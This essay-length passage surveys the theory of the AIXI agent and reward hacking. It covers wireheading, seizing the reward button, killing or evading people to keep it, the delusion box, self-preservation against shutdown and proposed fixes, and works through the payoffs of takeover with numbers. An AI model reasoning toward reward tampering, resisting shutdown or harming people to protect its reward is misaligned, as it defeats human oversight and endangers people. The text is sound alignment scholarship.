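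Developers already use recognizers of this kind. A reward model is a network that learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and its scores serve as the reward in training a language model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and it also exploited the few they had held out, which it had only read about. The researchers had set out to create such a model, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces one. But it does show that a language model able to write a good recipe may still add chocolate where it doesn't belong, because it has learned that this raises the score.

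## Would AIXI seize control of its own reward?

A model that adds chocolate to every recipe exploits a mistake in the scoring but leaves other people in charge of the score. AIXI might do better by taking over whatever produces its reward. If people reward it by pressing a button, it could hold the button down itself and keep them away from it. This is usually called wireheading, after the idea of a wire that stimulates the brain's pleasure centre. Wireheading became the standard account on LessWrong of what AIXI would do, and people often added that AIXI would kill everyone first. Hutter's formula supports the claim that AIXI would seize the button, given some assumptions that people on LessWrong did not always state. The claim that it would kill everyone needs a further argument, and Hutter denied ever having agreed to it.

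### Who said it first

On 24 April 2002, Hutter described his agent to a mailing list about theories in which every possible universe exists, and invited its members to discuss it. Wei Dai replied the next day in *Re: decision theory papers*, pointing out that the agent's real goals lie outside it, in the part of the environment that judges its actions and sends the rewards. Unless this judge is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will find weaknesses in it and collect rewards without achieving anything its designers wanted, which Dai compared to drug abuse. He added that assuming a sufficiently intelligent judge only moves the problem around.

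Dai wanted to put the judging inside the agent and let its goals refer to the hidden state of the world. He argued that people's goals must work this way, because people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. He expected his approach to be very difficult, since there was little theory about the internal states of arbitrary programs. By Dai's later account, Hutter did not respond.

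Dai's message may be the earliest written version of the argument about AIXI in particular, but Dai did not suggest that AIXI would hurt anyone. Hutter came closer to suggesting this in his January 2003 exposition, where he wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by "psychologically manipulating their human 'teachers', or by threatening them". He called this a general sociological problem that successful AI would cause, not one specific to AIXI. Where there were no people to manipulate, he thought AIXI might break into its reward feedback directly. But he expected it to resist the temptation, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because breaking in was unlikely to help it survive in the long term.

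A few weeks later, Yudkowsky offered to show that Goertzel's training plan, if used on AIXI, would wipe out humanity. The most vivid version of the argument came from a talk that Dai recalled in 2011, in which the speaker said that AIXI gets rid of all the humans, and then "it gets a brick, and puts it on the reward button". Dai first credited this to Yudkowsky, then found that the speaker was Roko, a LessWrong contributor. After more searching, he discovered that he had made a version of the argument himself nine years earlier. Yudkowsky and Roko added the killing of humans to the attack on the reward that Dai and Hutter had described.

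### When seizing the button pays

Suppose that honest work earns AIXI 0.8 a step. Taking the button requires ten steps that earn nothing, after which AIXI gets the maximum reward of 1 in every step. Over $n$ steps, honest work brings $0.8n$ and seizing the button brings $n - 10$. Seizing is better when

$$n - 10 > 0.8n, \quad \text{that is, when } n > 50.$$

At 50 steps both plans earn 40. At 1,000 steps honest work earns 800 and seizing earns 990.

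An attempt might also fail. If it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise leaves AIXI with nothing, it is worth $0.9(n-10)$, and AIXI needs more than 90 steps to make it worthwhile. More generally, let honest work pay $h$ a step, and let the attempt take $c$ steps and succeed with probability $p$. Seizing wins when

$$n > \frac{pc}{p-h},$$

provided that $p$ is greater than $h$. If it isn't, no lifetime is long enough. An AIXI that earns 0.8 a step will never take an 80% chance of success, so a well-guarded button is a real protection.

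High rewards for honest work also discourage a takeover, but less than one might expect. If honest work earns 0.99 per step, even a takeover that is certain to succeed needs more than 1,000 steps to come out ahead. If it earns the full 1, a takeover never comes out ahead as long as AIXI expects the rewards to continue. But trainers can lose interest or switch the machine off. Suppose they always give the full reward, but each step carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that the project ends and the rewards stop for good. If seizing the button takes ten steps and removes this risk from the start, a takeover has the higher expected reward if AIXI has at least 145 steps left.

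All of this depends on a long horizon, which designers can shorten by making each reward count for less than the one before. Suppose AIXI has an unlimited lifetime, earns a reward of 0.8 per step for honest work, and is certain to succeed at a takeover that takes ten steps. It will keep working if the discount is more than about 2.2% per step, but it will still press the button if it can reach it in a single step.

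AIXI also has to learn what the button does. If its trainers press the button only after acts of kindness, AIXI can't tell from its history whether the kindness or the press brings the reward. An accidental press would let it tell, because a program in which kindness brings the reward would not predict a reward at that moment.

Without such an accident, AIXI could test the button. Suppose it gives only 10% of the weight to programs in which its own press brings reward, and it gets a chance to press the button for one step. The press yields 1 if those programs are right and 0 if they are wrong, so its expected reward is 0.1, which is 0.7 less than honest work would bring. If the press works, AIXI can keep pressing and gain an extra 0.2 in every later step. Before the test, that prospect adds an expected 0.02 per later step, so the test increases expected total reward if more than 35 steps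 remain after it.

The calculation assumes that a failed test does no lasting harm. If the trainers notice the attempt and disconnect AIXI, it loses all its future reward, just as it would by choosing the wrong one of Hutter's two doors. Hutter described a similar problem with a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stops for good before it can learn to recharge. He concluded that a robot in the real world needs some built-in ability to survive. AIXI might end the same way if it investigated its reward by pulling at the wires, especially as it has no model of itself.

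A commenter on *Save the princess*, a LessWrong post about AIXI and utility functions, objected that the reward need not come from a mechanism the agent can influence. This is mathematically correct, because AIXI cannot seize control of its reward if none of its actions can affect how the environment computes it. But useful rewards usually depend on what people think or what sensors detect, and a machine that acts in the world can influence both. Another LessWrong commenter imagined an AIXI whose camera gives it a high reward for looking at a happy puppy. In a bare laboratory it follows the puppy around, but if it has a printer and sticky tape, it prints a picture of a happy puppy and tapes it to the camera.

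### What would happen to the people

None of these calculations requires AIXI to kill anyone. The argument that it would kill people applies once it has the button, when the main threat to its reward is that someone will take the button back. Suppose a million steps remain, each worth a reward of 1, and there is a 0.1% chance that people will retake the button at once and keep it. Leaving them alone reduces AIXI's expected reward by 1,000, so it would give up as many as 1,000 steps of reward to remove the threat completely.

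A LessWrong commenter argued that AIXI could be dangerous even with its reward at the maximum. In the commenter's example, an asteroid is due to destroy AIXI's computer in 2036. The collision would end all of AIXI's later reward, so it would design a rocket, take over factories to build it, push the asteroid off course and then return to receiving maximum reward. The commenter then asked readers to replace the asteroid with a person who plans to unplug AIXI in 2013.

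Even so, killing people is only one way to stop them. Another commenter thought it would be simpler and less risky for the machine to build a spaceship and leave with the button on board, since nobody would seriously bother to chase it. The best plan depends on how well people can fight, how far they can follow and how long AIXI expects to live. The formula doesn't settle any of this, so the confident claim that AIXI would kill its users doesn't follow from it. But the formula also gives people's lives no value of their own, so AIXI would spare them only if that brought at least as much reward as getting rid of them.

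Hutter's comparison with hard drugs is a weaker defence than it looks. Suppose a robot has 100 steps to live and receives a reward of 0.8 a step for keeping itself in working order. If it locks its reward at 1 and then neglects its battery, which runs flat after 20 steps, it collects at most 20 instead of 80, so Hutter is right that it should refuse. But it could instead take ten steps to lock its reward and keep charging its battery afterwards, for a total of 90. Drug users find such discipline difficult because the drug impairs their judgement, whereas a false reward leaves AIXI's planning intact. Hutter discussed the problem again at a conference in 2010. According to a LessWrong commenter, he said he could prove that AIXI would leave its reward alone in some cases, but not in all.

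### What Hutter did or did not agree to

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, in which he suggested that an AI might be safer as a tool that gives advice than as an agent that acts. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky presented Hutter as a rare designer who had recognized the danger in his own design. He wrote that Hutter, after discussion with people from the institute, had realized that "AIXI would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button".

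A LessWrong reader who knew Hutter slightly thought this sounded unlike him. Carl Shulman had similarly said that an informal argument of Yudkowsky's about AIXI deceiving itself had convinced "the AIXI originators", and the reader asked him for his source. Shulman remembered overhearing a conversation at a Singularity Summit in which Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA, not Hutter, resisted Yudkowsky's argument at first and agreed later.

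The reader then wrote to Hutter, who replied, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." Hutter pointed to his article *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) for his views on AIXI and the singularity. He had no time for blog discussions but authorized the reader to correct the record.

Yudkowsky agreed that the reader should post all this, along with his own answer. He said he had noticed that Hutter tended to talk himself out of conclusions and then needed convincing again, and that people generally believe they have always held their present opinions. He allowed that he might have misremembered the conversation, but he had a fairly strong memory of Hutter responding to the worry about the button by proposing an equation for a version of AIXI that discounts the future extremely steeply. This version would stay in its box pressing its button as long as it did not expect anyone to disturb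 it in the next five seconds. Yudkowsky suggested that the two of them start again with no hard feelings and record a public conversation.

The equation supports Yudkowsky's account, because it is a very specific thing to remember and makes sense only as an answer to this worry. If Hutter did propose it, he took the danger seriously enough to look for a remedy, but that doesn't show he agreed that AIXI would kill its users. Shulman's recollection doesn't show this either, since it concerns someone else. On the written record, Hutter had recognized by January 2003 that a reward-driven machine might threaten people, and in 2012 he considered the rest unsettled. Yudkowsky should not have cited him in support without written evidence.

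Hutter later co-authored a stronger statement. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that AIXI's drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power "even at the expense of its creators", whatever form of reward those creators chose. They cite a 2022 paper that Hutter also co-authored. They hedge with "arguably" and do not say that anyone would die, but their claim is much closer to Yudkowsky's version than to Hutter's 2012 reply.

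### The delusion box

The first detailed formal treatment came from Mark Ring of IDSIA and the French researcher Laurent Orseau in 2011. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, added a device they called the delusion box to AIXI's usual setting. Everything the world sends to the agent passes through the box first. In each step the agent chooses an ordinary action $a^e_t$ and also a small program $d_t$ for the box to run. If the world produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

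$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the program changes nothing, but the agent may replace it with any other, including one that gives the same output whatever happens in the world. Ring and Orseau asked what four kinds of agent would do with the box. All four learn and plan roughly as AIXI does and differ only in what they maximize and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
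|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes | Sets its reward to 1 in every step |
| Goal-seeking | Quick success at a goal, judged from its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe | Feeds itself a sequence it can easily predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The hypotheses about the world that it rules out | Avoids constant use, since the box teaches it nothing about the world |

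For the reward-seeking agent, which includes AIXI, they worked out how sure it has to be that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to this, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box brings at least $P$, since the reward is 1 if the box is there. Not using it brings at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, on the generous assumption that honest work earns the full 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

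$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With an honest reward of 0.8, the required probability is about 83%. With an honest reward close to zero, 50% is enough. The goal-seeking agent may use the box at a much lower probability, because it prefers quick success. If reaching its goal honestly takes ten steps and the shortest convincing series of false observations takes three, it will use the box once it assigns the box's existence a probability above $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128.

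The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal to seize, but its utility function depends only on what it observes, so false observations satisfy it just as well as true ones. Replacing AIXI's reward with a goal is therefore not enough, because the goal also has to refer to something the agent can't fake.

Ring and Orseau then let the world read and rewrite the agent's program, so that the agent could in effect die. In a simple case they considered, the world can replace the reward-seeking agent with a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets its own observations to 0. The reward-seeking agent can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step as long as its program remains intact, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only purpose is to survive. It can still see its surroundings because it needs to falsify only the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have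 to falsify everything they see, so they cannot see danger. Ring and Orseau suggested that a goal-seeking agent might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

They presented their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems, and gave proofs where they could. The argument about AIXI is convincing, but it assumes that the box exists and that the agent can use it without penalty. It shows that AIXI's goal gives it no reason to avoid deceiving itself, but leaves open whether a real machine would get the chance. The model also contains no people, so it does not show that the survival-minded agent would attack anyone.

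Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a general intelligence. It is certainly the hardest to fool, but an agent whose only goal is to learn has no more reason than AIXI to avoid experiments that harm people.

### Whether trained machines would behave like AIXI

On LessWrong, the claim soon extended beyond AIXI to similar systems. One person expected a well-trained AI to ask permission before doing anything people might dislike, because its trainers would have rewarded it for asking ever since it was very simple. A contributor replied that a young AIXI would ask permission too, for as long as people could withhold its reward, but that "AIXI-ish devices wipe out their users" and take control of their reward buttons as soon as they can do so safely.

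The reply is sound for AIXI but much less certain for other learning machines. In another exchange, two commenters discussed a program whose trainers press a button each time it writes a prime number on a blackboard. The first argued that training adjusts the program until its internal model gives high scores to plans that put primes on the board. A plan to press the button puts no primes there, so the program gives it a low score and never carries it out. The program might even write a request not to force its robotic arm onto the button.

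The second commenter replied that the program never stops learning. If the trainers began to reward square numbers, it would switch from primes to squares, and if it ever touched the button, it would abandon both for the button. On this view, the program pursued primes only for the reward.

The disagreement is over whether the program would ever touch the button. AIXI doesn't need to try the button to learn what it does, because it compares all possible futures and can predict the result once its model includes the button. An ordinary learning program improves by small changes to what it already does, and may settle into earning reward as intended and never have reason to stop. The commenter who expected an AI to ask permission also made this point, and thought designers should want exactly this behavior. That is a reasonable hope for a weak program, but it becomes less reliable as a program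 gets better at predicting the results of things it has never tried, an ability AIXI has without limit.

By the time of its paper *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, the Singularity Institute worried mainly about a machine with the wrong goal, which would be dangerous even if it never tampered with its reward. The paper focuses on future machines whose utility functions assign value to states of the world, and it sets reward-seeking machines aside in a note. According to the note, such an agent may hijack its own reward, and may be unable to become superintelligent because it does not model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware.

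### Replacing the reward

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) agreed that highly intelligent reward maximizers would behave badly, and proposed an AIXI-like agent that learns what to value instead of being given a reward or a finished goal. This value-learner starts with many possible utility functions and learns from experience which of them is probably right. It rates each future by averaging the scores these functions give it, weighted by how likely each function is to be right.

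A cleaning robot might assign a probability of 0.9 to the idea that clean floors are what matters, and 0.1 to the idea that only the camera's report of clean floors matters. Cleaning the floor scores 0.8 under either idea. Covering the lens with a picture of a clean floor scores 0 under the first and 1 under the second, or 0.1 on average, so the robot cleans. Dewey argued that the conditions for good behaviour were in some ways less demanding for value-learners, such as this robot, than for other designs, because the designers don't have to write down the right goal in advance.

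The value-learner's safety depends on what its designers count as evidence about the goal. If the robot accepts anything its teachers say, it could threaten them until they say that a picture of a clean floor is good enough, which is the kind of manipulation Hutter had described. If it understands that frightened people lie, it learns nothing from their statement, so the threat is useless.

Tim Tyler started a Usenet thread named after Dewey's paper, *Learning What to Value* (Tyler, 2011), in which Curt Welch raised a blunter objection to the paper. Welch argued that every machine of the kind Dewey discussed must contain hardware that calculates how good an outcome is, and that this hardware is part of the world. A sufficiently intelligent machine could therefore tamper with it, whether its designers called the result a reward or a utility. Tyler did not think all such machines would do so,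 but he thought it likely unless their designers took special care.

Welch's objection does not work against an ideal agent. An agent whose utility is the number of clean rooms in a building gains nothing by tampering with its hardware, because it judges the result by its current utility function, and tampering doesn't clean any rooms. The objection is stronger when applied to building such an agent, because engineers can train a machine only through signals that some piece of hardware delivers. They may believe they have built a machine to maximize the number of clean rooms when it actually maximizes the signal that reports clean rooms.

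Later proposals also tried to tie the goal to the world. Hibbard's model-based utility functions were one attempt. Another came from a LessWrong post, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, which starts from the observation that everything that happens follows from the program the world runs on and the agent's actions. It therefore defines utility directly on these two things. In simplified notation, with $q$ for the world's program, the agent chooses its actions to maximize

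$$\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m),$$

where the sum covers the programs that fit its history. A false picture on the camera doesn't help, because $U$ looks at the program and not at the picture. This is close to what Dai had asked for in 2002, and it runs into the difficulty he expected. As with Hibbard's design, somebody still has to define what counts as a person, in this case within an arbitrary program.

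In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Tom Everitt and Hutter kept the reward but had the agent treat it as evidence about an unknown utility function. According to the paper, a constraint on the agent's actions removes the incentive to seize the reward. Roughly, the agent may take an action only if the rewards it expects to see afterwards agree with its beliefs about how good the outcome would really be. Holding down the button fails this test because the agent expects a reward of 1 from a situation it has no reason to think is good. The designers do not have to list the forbidden actions, because the constraint refers only to the agent's own beliefs. But the constraint will not correct those beliefs if they are wrong about what is good.

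*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) takes the opposite approach and limits the agent's opportunities. According to the paper, AIXI can't be made to solve arbitrary tasks because it eventually hijacks its reward. The proposed alternative, BoMAI, works in short episodes with a human operator in a sealed room, and opening the door ends the episode. BoMAI maximizes only the reward within the current episode, so power over the outside world would come too late to increase it. With the earlier numbers, the ten steps needed to seize the button lie outside its horizon. The design still depends on the room and on the operator inside it, whom the agent can try to persuade.

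Wyeth and Hutter return to AIXI itself and replace its sum of rewards with a utility function that can score whole histories of actions and observations. This exposes a problem that was hidden when AIXI used rewards. Some of the programs in AIXI's formula print a few observations and then stop printing, and no procedure can identify them all in advance. If such programs hold 10% of the weight, the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to only 90%. One interpretation is that the missing 10% is AIXI's chance of dying.

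They give an example with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by one half, and the weight halves with each later step. Always choosing action 1 is worth $\frac12 + \frac14 + \frac18 + \cdots = 1$. Always choosing action 2 is worth $2\left(\frac14 + \frac1{16} + \frac1{64} + \cdots\right) = \frac23$, so the cautious policy is better.

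The example assigns death a value of zero, which gives an agent with positive rewards a reason to survive. Wyeth and Hutter point to earlier work on agents whose rewards are all negative. These agents become suicidal because zero is the best outcome available to them. AIXI's survival drive, which makes it dangerous to anyone near its reward button, therefore depends partly on the range of rewards its designers choose.

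Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to death. They also consider treating it as complete ignorance about what comes next, and show that this can make the agent's values somewhat easier to approximate by computer. They prove that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function, roughly meaning one whose value changes only slightly with events in the very distant future. A designer can therefore give AIXI almost any goal that can be written as a score for histories. But if the score depends only on observations, the agent will still use a delusion box when it finds one.

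## Two later objections to AIXI as a model: it stands outside its world, and its prior is arbitrary

The argument that AIXI would kill people to avoid being switched off assumes that it would expect its rewards to end when its computer does. In 2014 Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares of MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was by then called, argued that AIXI cannot properly understand that its computer could be destroyed. AIXI computes from outside the world and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it, so its formula has no place for damage to the agent itself. Yudkowsky had noticed part of this problem in 2003, when he objected that AIXI can't reason about copies of itself. Hibbard raised a separate objection in 2008, that AIXI's measure of a world's simplicity depends on an arbitrary choice of computer.

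### The anvil problem

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. AIXI's formula makes the same assumption, because it treats AIXI as taking the best action in every future cycle. It has no term for a future in which a falling object has crushed the computer that chooses the actions.

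Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) explains what could go wrong through a dialogue between a speaker who holds his and Yudkowsky's view and an imaginary defender of AIXI. The usual example is an AIXI that controls a robot and drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Suppose it receives a reward of 0.8 per step for scientific work, has never been damaged, and considers three programs that all fit its history.

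| Program | What it predicts after the anvil falls | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The laboratory carries on as before | 0.8 |
| Freed | The robot's body was in the way, and work goes better without it | 1.0 |
| Silent | The camera shows black and there is no reward, forever | 0 |

With 1,000 steps left, leaving the anvil alone earns 800 under all three programs. If Freed has 8% of the weight, Silent has 1% and the other program has 91%, the expected reward for dropping the anvil is 0.91 × 800 + 0.08 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 808, so AIXI drops it. AIXI does this whenever Freed has more than four times the weight of Silent, and being three bits shorter is enough to give Freed that advantage. AIXI's experience can't correct these weights, because the programs make identical predictions until the anvil falls, and by then AIXI has been destroyed and can't learn from the result.

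Bensinger expected Silent to have little weight because a program that reproduces the whole history and then prints an endless blank needs extra instructions for the blank, so some program that simply carries on will be shorter. He compared this to someone who has burned and cut themselves in strange ways while making toast. Even then, they would hardly conclude that the universe will end if they try the toaster again.

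The defender in the dialogue suggests training AIXI to be careful by lowering its reward whenever it lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger answers that AIXI would then learn to avoid what its trainers think is deadly, and they may overlook some dangers. AIXI also couldn't learn from a brief penalty what it would be like to lose all reward forever, so it might still jump off the cliff if it suspected a large reward at the bottom. And since it would be penalized only when someone was near the punishment button, it would have good reason to test the cliff when no one was there.

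### Can AIXI learn that it is mortal?

Three AIXI specialists commented anonymously on a draft of the dialogue. One saw no real difference between having no more observations and seeing "nothing" forever with the worst possible reward. Silent predicts something like this, so AIXI can at least consider its own death. Another specialist interpreted the programs that stop printing as a belief in death, and put the initial probability of dying at step $t$ at about $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the number of bits needed to specify $t$. For a typical step around the millionth, that is about 20 bits, or one chance in a million. The specialist thought the right experience might raise the probability almost to 1, and wanted someone to prove or disprove this.

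The remaining question is whether experience can give Silent enough weight in time. The first specialist argued that any learner, including a person, may try something deadly before learning it is dangerous. A parent on LessWrong agreed, writing that such mistakes would have maimed or killed their children if nobody had watched them.

Bensinger thought people had evidence that AIXI could not use. Someone who sees other people die or suffer brain damage can conclude that the same could happen to them, because they are the same kind of thing as those people. AIXI can watch other machines break, but it has no hypothesis in which it is itself exactly such a machine.

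AIXI may not need such a hypothesis if it has suffered some damage of its own. One commenter imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places and shares data between them. When one machine breaks, AIXI loses its cameras and arms at that site. After a few losses, the shortest program that fits the history will probably contain a general rule that a broken machine sends nothing and does nothing. This rule also covers the case where they all break.

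Bensinger had anticipated evidence of this kind. He noted that many people accept that brain damage impairs the mind and still expect death to free it. But a program that treats the last loss differently from the earlier ones needs extra bits for the exception, so AIXI's preference for short programs favours the realistic belief in this case. However, the damage must leave the rest of the system running. If people switched AIXI off and on again, it would notice nothing except perhaps a jump in the time.

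Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, has developed a more exact version of this reply. Wyeth reports that Hutter always insisted AIXI would not drop the anvil, because people long believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. The two eventually found that they had been making different assumptions about what AIXI does after someone tampers with its actions. On the simplest reading, AIXI carries on as if a clumsy friend had been choosing its actions for a while. In the LessWrong post *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, Wyeth offers a small extension of AIXI as the answer to the anvil problem. The extended agent ignores the record of its past actions and recalculates what it would have chosen at each step.

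Suppose engineers harmlessly disturb the robot's circuits. The agent calculates that it chose to raise the right arm, but its camera shows the left arm moving. The best explanation is a program that contains the physics of the circuits, and the same physics predicts that an anvil would disrupt every later action and perhaps end all reward. The agent therefore avoids the anvil. To do so, it only has to learn that damage to the computer changes what happens after it makes a choice, not that the computer makes its choices.

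Wyeth proved that if the interference follows a computable rule, the extended agent does as well as an undamaged AIXI would in a world that altered each action it received. This is a good answer to the anvil problem, provided that the engineers finish their experiments before the robot can reach anything heavy enough to destroy it. Wyeth could not prove that the agent would understand the benefit of more computing power.

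### Games that depend on more than actions

Soares's objection concerns what others can observe about a machine apart from its actions. In his example, a robot carrying $1 of cargo meets an agent called Omega, which carries $100. Omega will trade only if it is certain that the robot will drop its dollar, so it inspects the first eight registers of the robot's memory and agrees only if they hold a short program that will obviously drop the dollar on the next turn. A simple hand-written program can win this game. AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, controls only the register that holds its next action and can't rewrite the others, so it never gets the $100, however often it plays.

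In a more realistic version of the game, Omega can detect the robot's waste heat. The robot and Omega get 2 each if they cooperate. The robot can get 3 by cheating, but working out how to cheat takes a long computation, which heats it up. Omega can protect itself by defecting, which leaves both with 1. If Omega defects whenever the robot heats up, a sensible robot avoids long computations and gets 2. AIXItl runs its enormous search in every cycle, so it is always hot and gets 1.

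Wyeth replies that such situations almost never occur in practice, and that nobody could read AIXI's code because no program computes AIXI. The second reply doesn't apply to AIXItl, which does have code. But a person couldn't rewrite their own brain to satisfy Omega either, and Hutter's theorem about AIXItl doesn't cover these games or the copy game. Soares himself concluded only that AIXI, though a powerful model of intelligence, was unsuitable for studying machines that change their own code, the subject that mattered most to MIRI.

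### What Wyeth and Hutter proved

The programs in AIXI's formula receive its actions as input and do not have to predict them. The most obvious way to put AIXI inside its world is to require the programs to predict the whole history, including the actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They found that people usually assumed this agent would fail but had not proved that it would.

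Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI's prior on a very easy environment with two actions, 0 and 1, in which the reward always equals the action. AIXI learns this rule because the program for it never makes a mistake and so keeps its share of the prior's weight. The probability AIXI's prior gives to the whole run of correct rewards never drops below that share. But Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some endless sequences of actions, joint AIXI's prior never becomes reliably certain of the next reward. The probability it gives to the correct reward falls short of 1 again and again. If that probability were 0.9 on a hundred occasions, the prior would have given the whole run of correct rewards a probability of at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000, and this figure would keep shrinking towards zero as the shortfalls continued.

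In joint AIXI, the agent's actions affect the weights of the programs. A program gains weight by predicting those actions, even if it predicts rewards no better than other programs.

Wyeth and Hutter also found that a small change removes the failure in this environment. The prior's probabilities for the possible next rewards add up to less than 1, as they do in AIXI. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the prior eventually learn any computable environment that involves no chance, whatever the actions are. So the original prior does learn not to expect the wrong reward, but it mistakenly keeps setting aside some probability for the data to end. If that missing probability stands for death, joint AIXI overestimates the chance of death, which is the opposite of what the anvil argument predicts.

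The theorems allow an adversary to choose the actions. Joint AIXI would choose its own and might never produce a harmful sequence, so the theorems do not show that it would behave badly, let alone that AIXI would drop an anvil. It is an open problem whether the rescaled prior also learns environments that involve chance.

Wyeth and Hutter think most highly of a repair by MIRI researchers that uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. This allows the agent to consider worlds that contain agents like itself, and a procedure can approximate such an agent's choices more and more closely as it runs. The repair's main weakness is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it isn't clear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. Another design, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own behaviour as well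 as about the world, and plans only one step ahead. Orseau and Ring went furthest by treating the agent as just some of the bits in the world's computation. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

The objection does little to weaken the argument that AIXI would seize its reward button, because the button is outside the agent and AIXI can learn about it from ordinary experience.

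The claim that AIXI would kill people to avoid being unplugged is less secure, because an AIXI that has never been damaged may see nothing wrong with being unplugged. But the experiments that would teach it not to drop an anvil on itself would also teach it to resist being unplugged. AIXI is least useful as an example of an intelligence explosion. Bensinger argued that an agent that does not see its thinking as part of the physical world would not improve its own hardware intelligently.

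### Which worlds count as simple?

The weights in AIXI's formula depend on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction, because any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator of fixed length, so a different choice adds only a limited number of mistakes. No similar bound is known for AIXI, and the universal intelligence measure has the same weakness. Legg and Hutter had warned that the choice could affect how agents compare, but they thought one could simply pick a machine.

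In December 2008 Hibbard proved, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, that the choice of universal machine can determine almost the entire score. For any environment, he could build a universal machine that runs it when given the one-bit program 1. Programs that start with a few 0s (for example, one to twenty) and then a 1 do nothing. Every other environment needs twenty-one 0s in front of its ordinary program. The favoured environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have less than one millionth.

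An agent's score on this machine is half its reward in the favoured environment, plus less than a millionth. If that environment is chess against an opponent Deep Blue always beats, Deep Blue gets almost the highest possible score, although Legg and Hutter had ranked it very low. Even AIXI can score lower than another agent, but only when it uses a different reference machine from the one that sets the score. Hibbard described an environment that contains a table of AIXI's behaviour over its first steps. During those steps, it gives AIXI no reward and gives a rival the maximum. If those steps carry most of the weight and the scoring machine favours this environment, the rival scores higher.

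Hibbard also questioned whether the intelligence measure should give simple environments more weight at all. Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short answers, but the environments in the measure are the questions, and a test should arguably give more weight to harder questions.

Giving all worlds equal weight doesn't work either. Hibbard considered finite worlds that never return to an earlier state and gave equal weight to all those of the same size. He proved that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. For every such world in which an action gets a reward of 1, there is another that is identical except that the action gets 0, so an agent can't use what it has learned to predict what comes next. A useful measure therefore has to favour some worlds over others. Hibbard suggested using worlds written in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations,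 which he expected to be more like the physical world.

### A prior that punishes exploration

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of machine can ruin AIXI itself. Their main device is a prior they call dogmatic. Suppose that total reward ranges from 0 to 1, and that a robot can earn 0.02 by always staying in its chair. In the hell world, everything happens just as the ordinary prior predicts while the robot stays seated, but once it gets up it never receives any reward again. The dogmatic prior gives the hell world a weight of $1/2$ and multiplies the whole ordinary prior by $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Getting up is then worth at most

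$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this is about 0.0099, which is less than the 0.02 for staying seated, so the robot stays in its chair even if getting up would really earn it 1. It can't learn this while seated, because the hell world and the ordinary prior then make identical predictions and their weights stay at a ratio of 100 to 1. The robot could find out that the threat is false only by getting up, and it will do that only if it comes to expect almost no reward from staying seated.

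The bias needed for this is small. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs at most seven extra bits to run any ordinary program. Seven bits would cause a predictor to make only a few more mistakes, but they can keep AIXI inactive indefinitely.

The same construction works for any computable behaviour. Leike and Hutter use it to push AIXI close to the minimum score on the intelligence measure. They start with a computable agent that already scores close to the minimum, such as one that copies a reward minimizer for a long time and then repeats a single action. They build a dogmatic prior around this agent, with $\varepsilon$ small enough that AIXI keeps imitating it for as long as rewards still count for much. The measure uses the ordinary reference machine, so AIXI scores almost as badly as the agent it imitates. Conversely, some reference machine gives an agent that does nothing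 a score close to the maximum.

They also showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal does not set it apart. Take an agent that always presses the left button, and suppose that a rival does better in some environment. At some point the rival must press a different button. Another computable environment produces the same history up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent presses left and 0 forever if it presses anything else. The rival does worse there. The same argument applies to every other agent.

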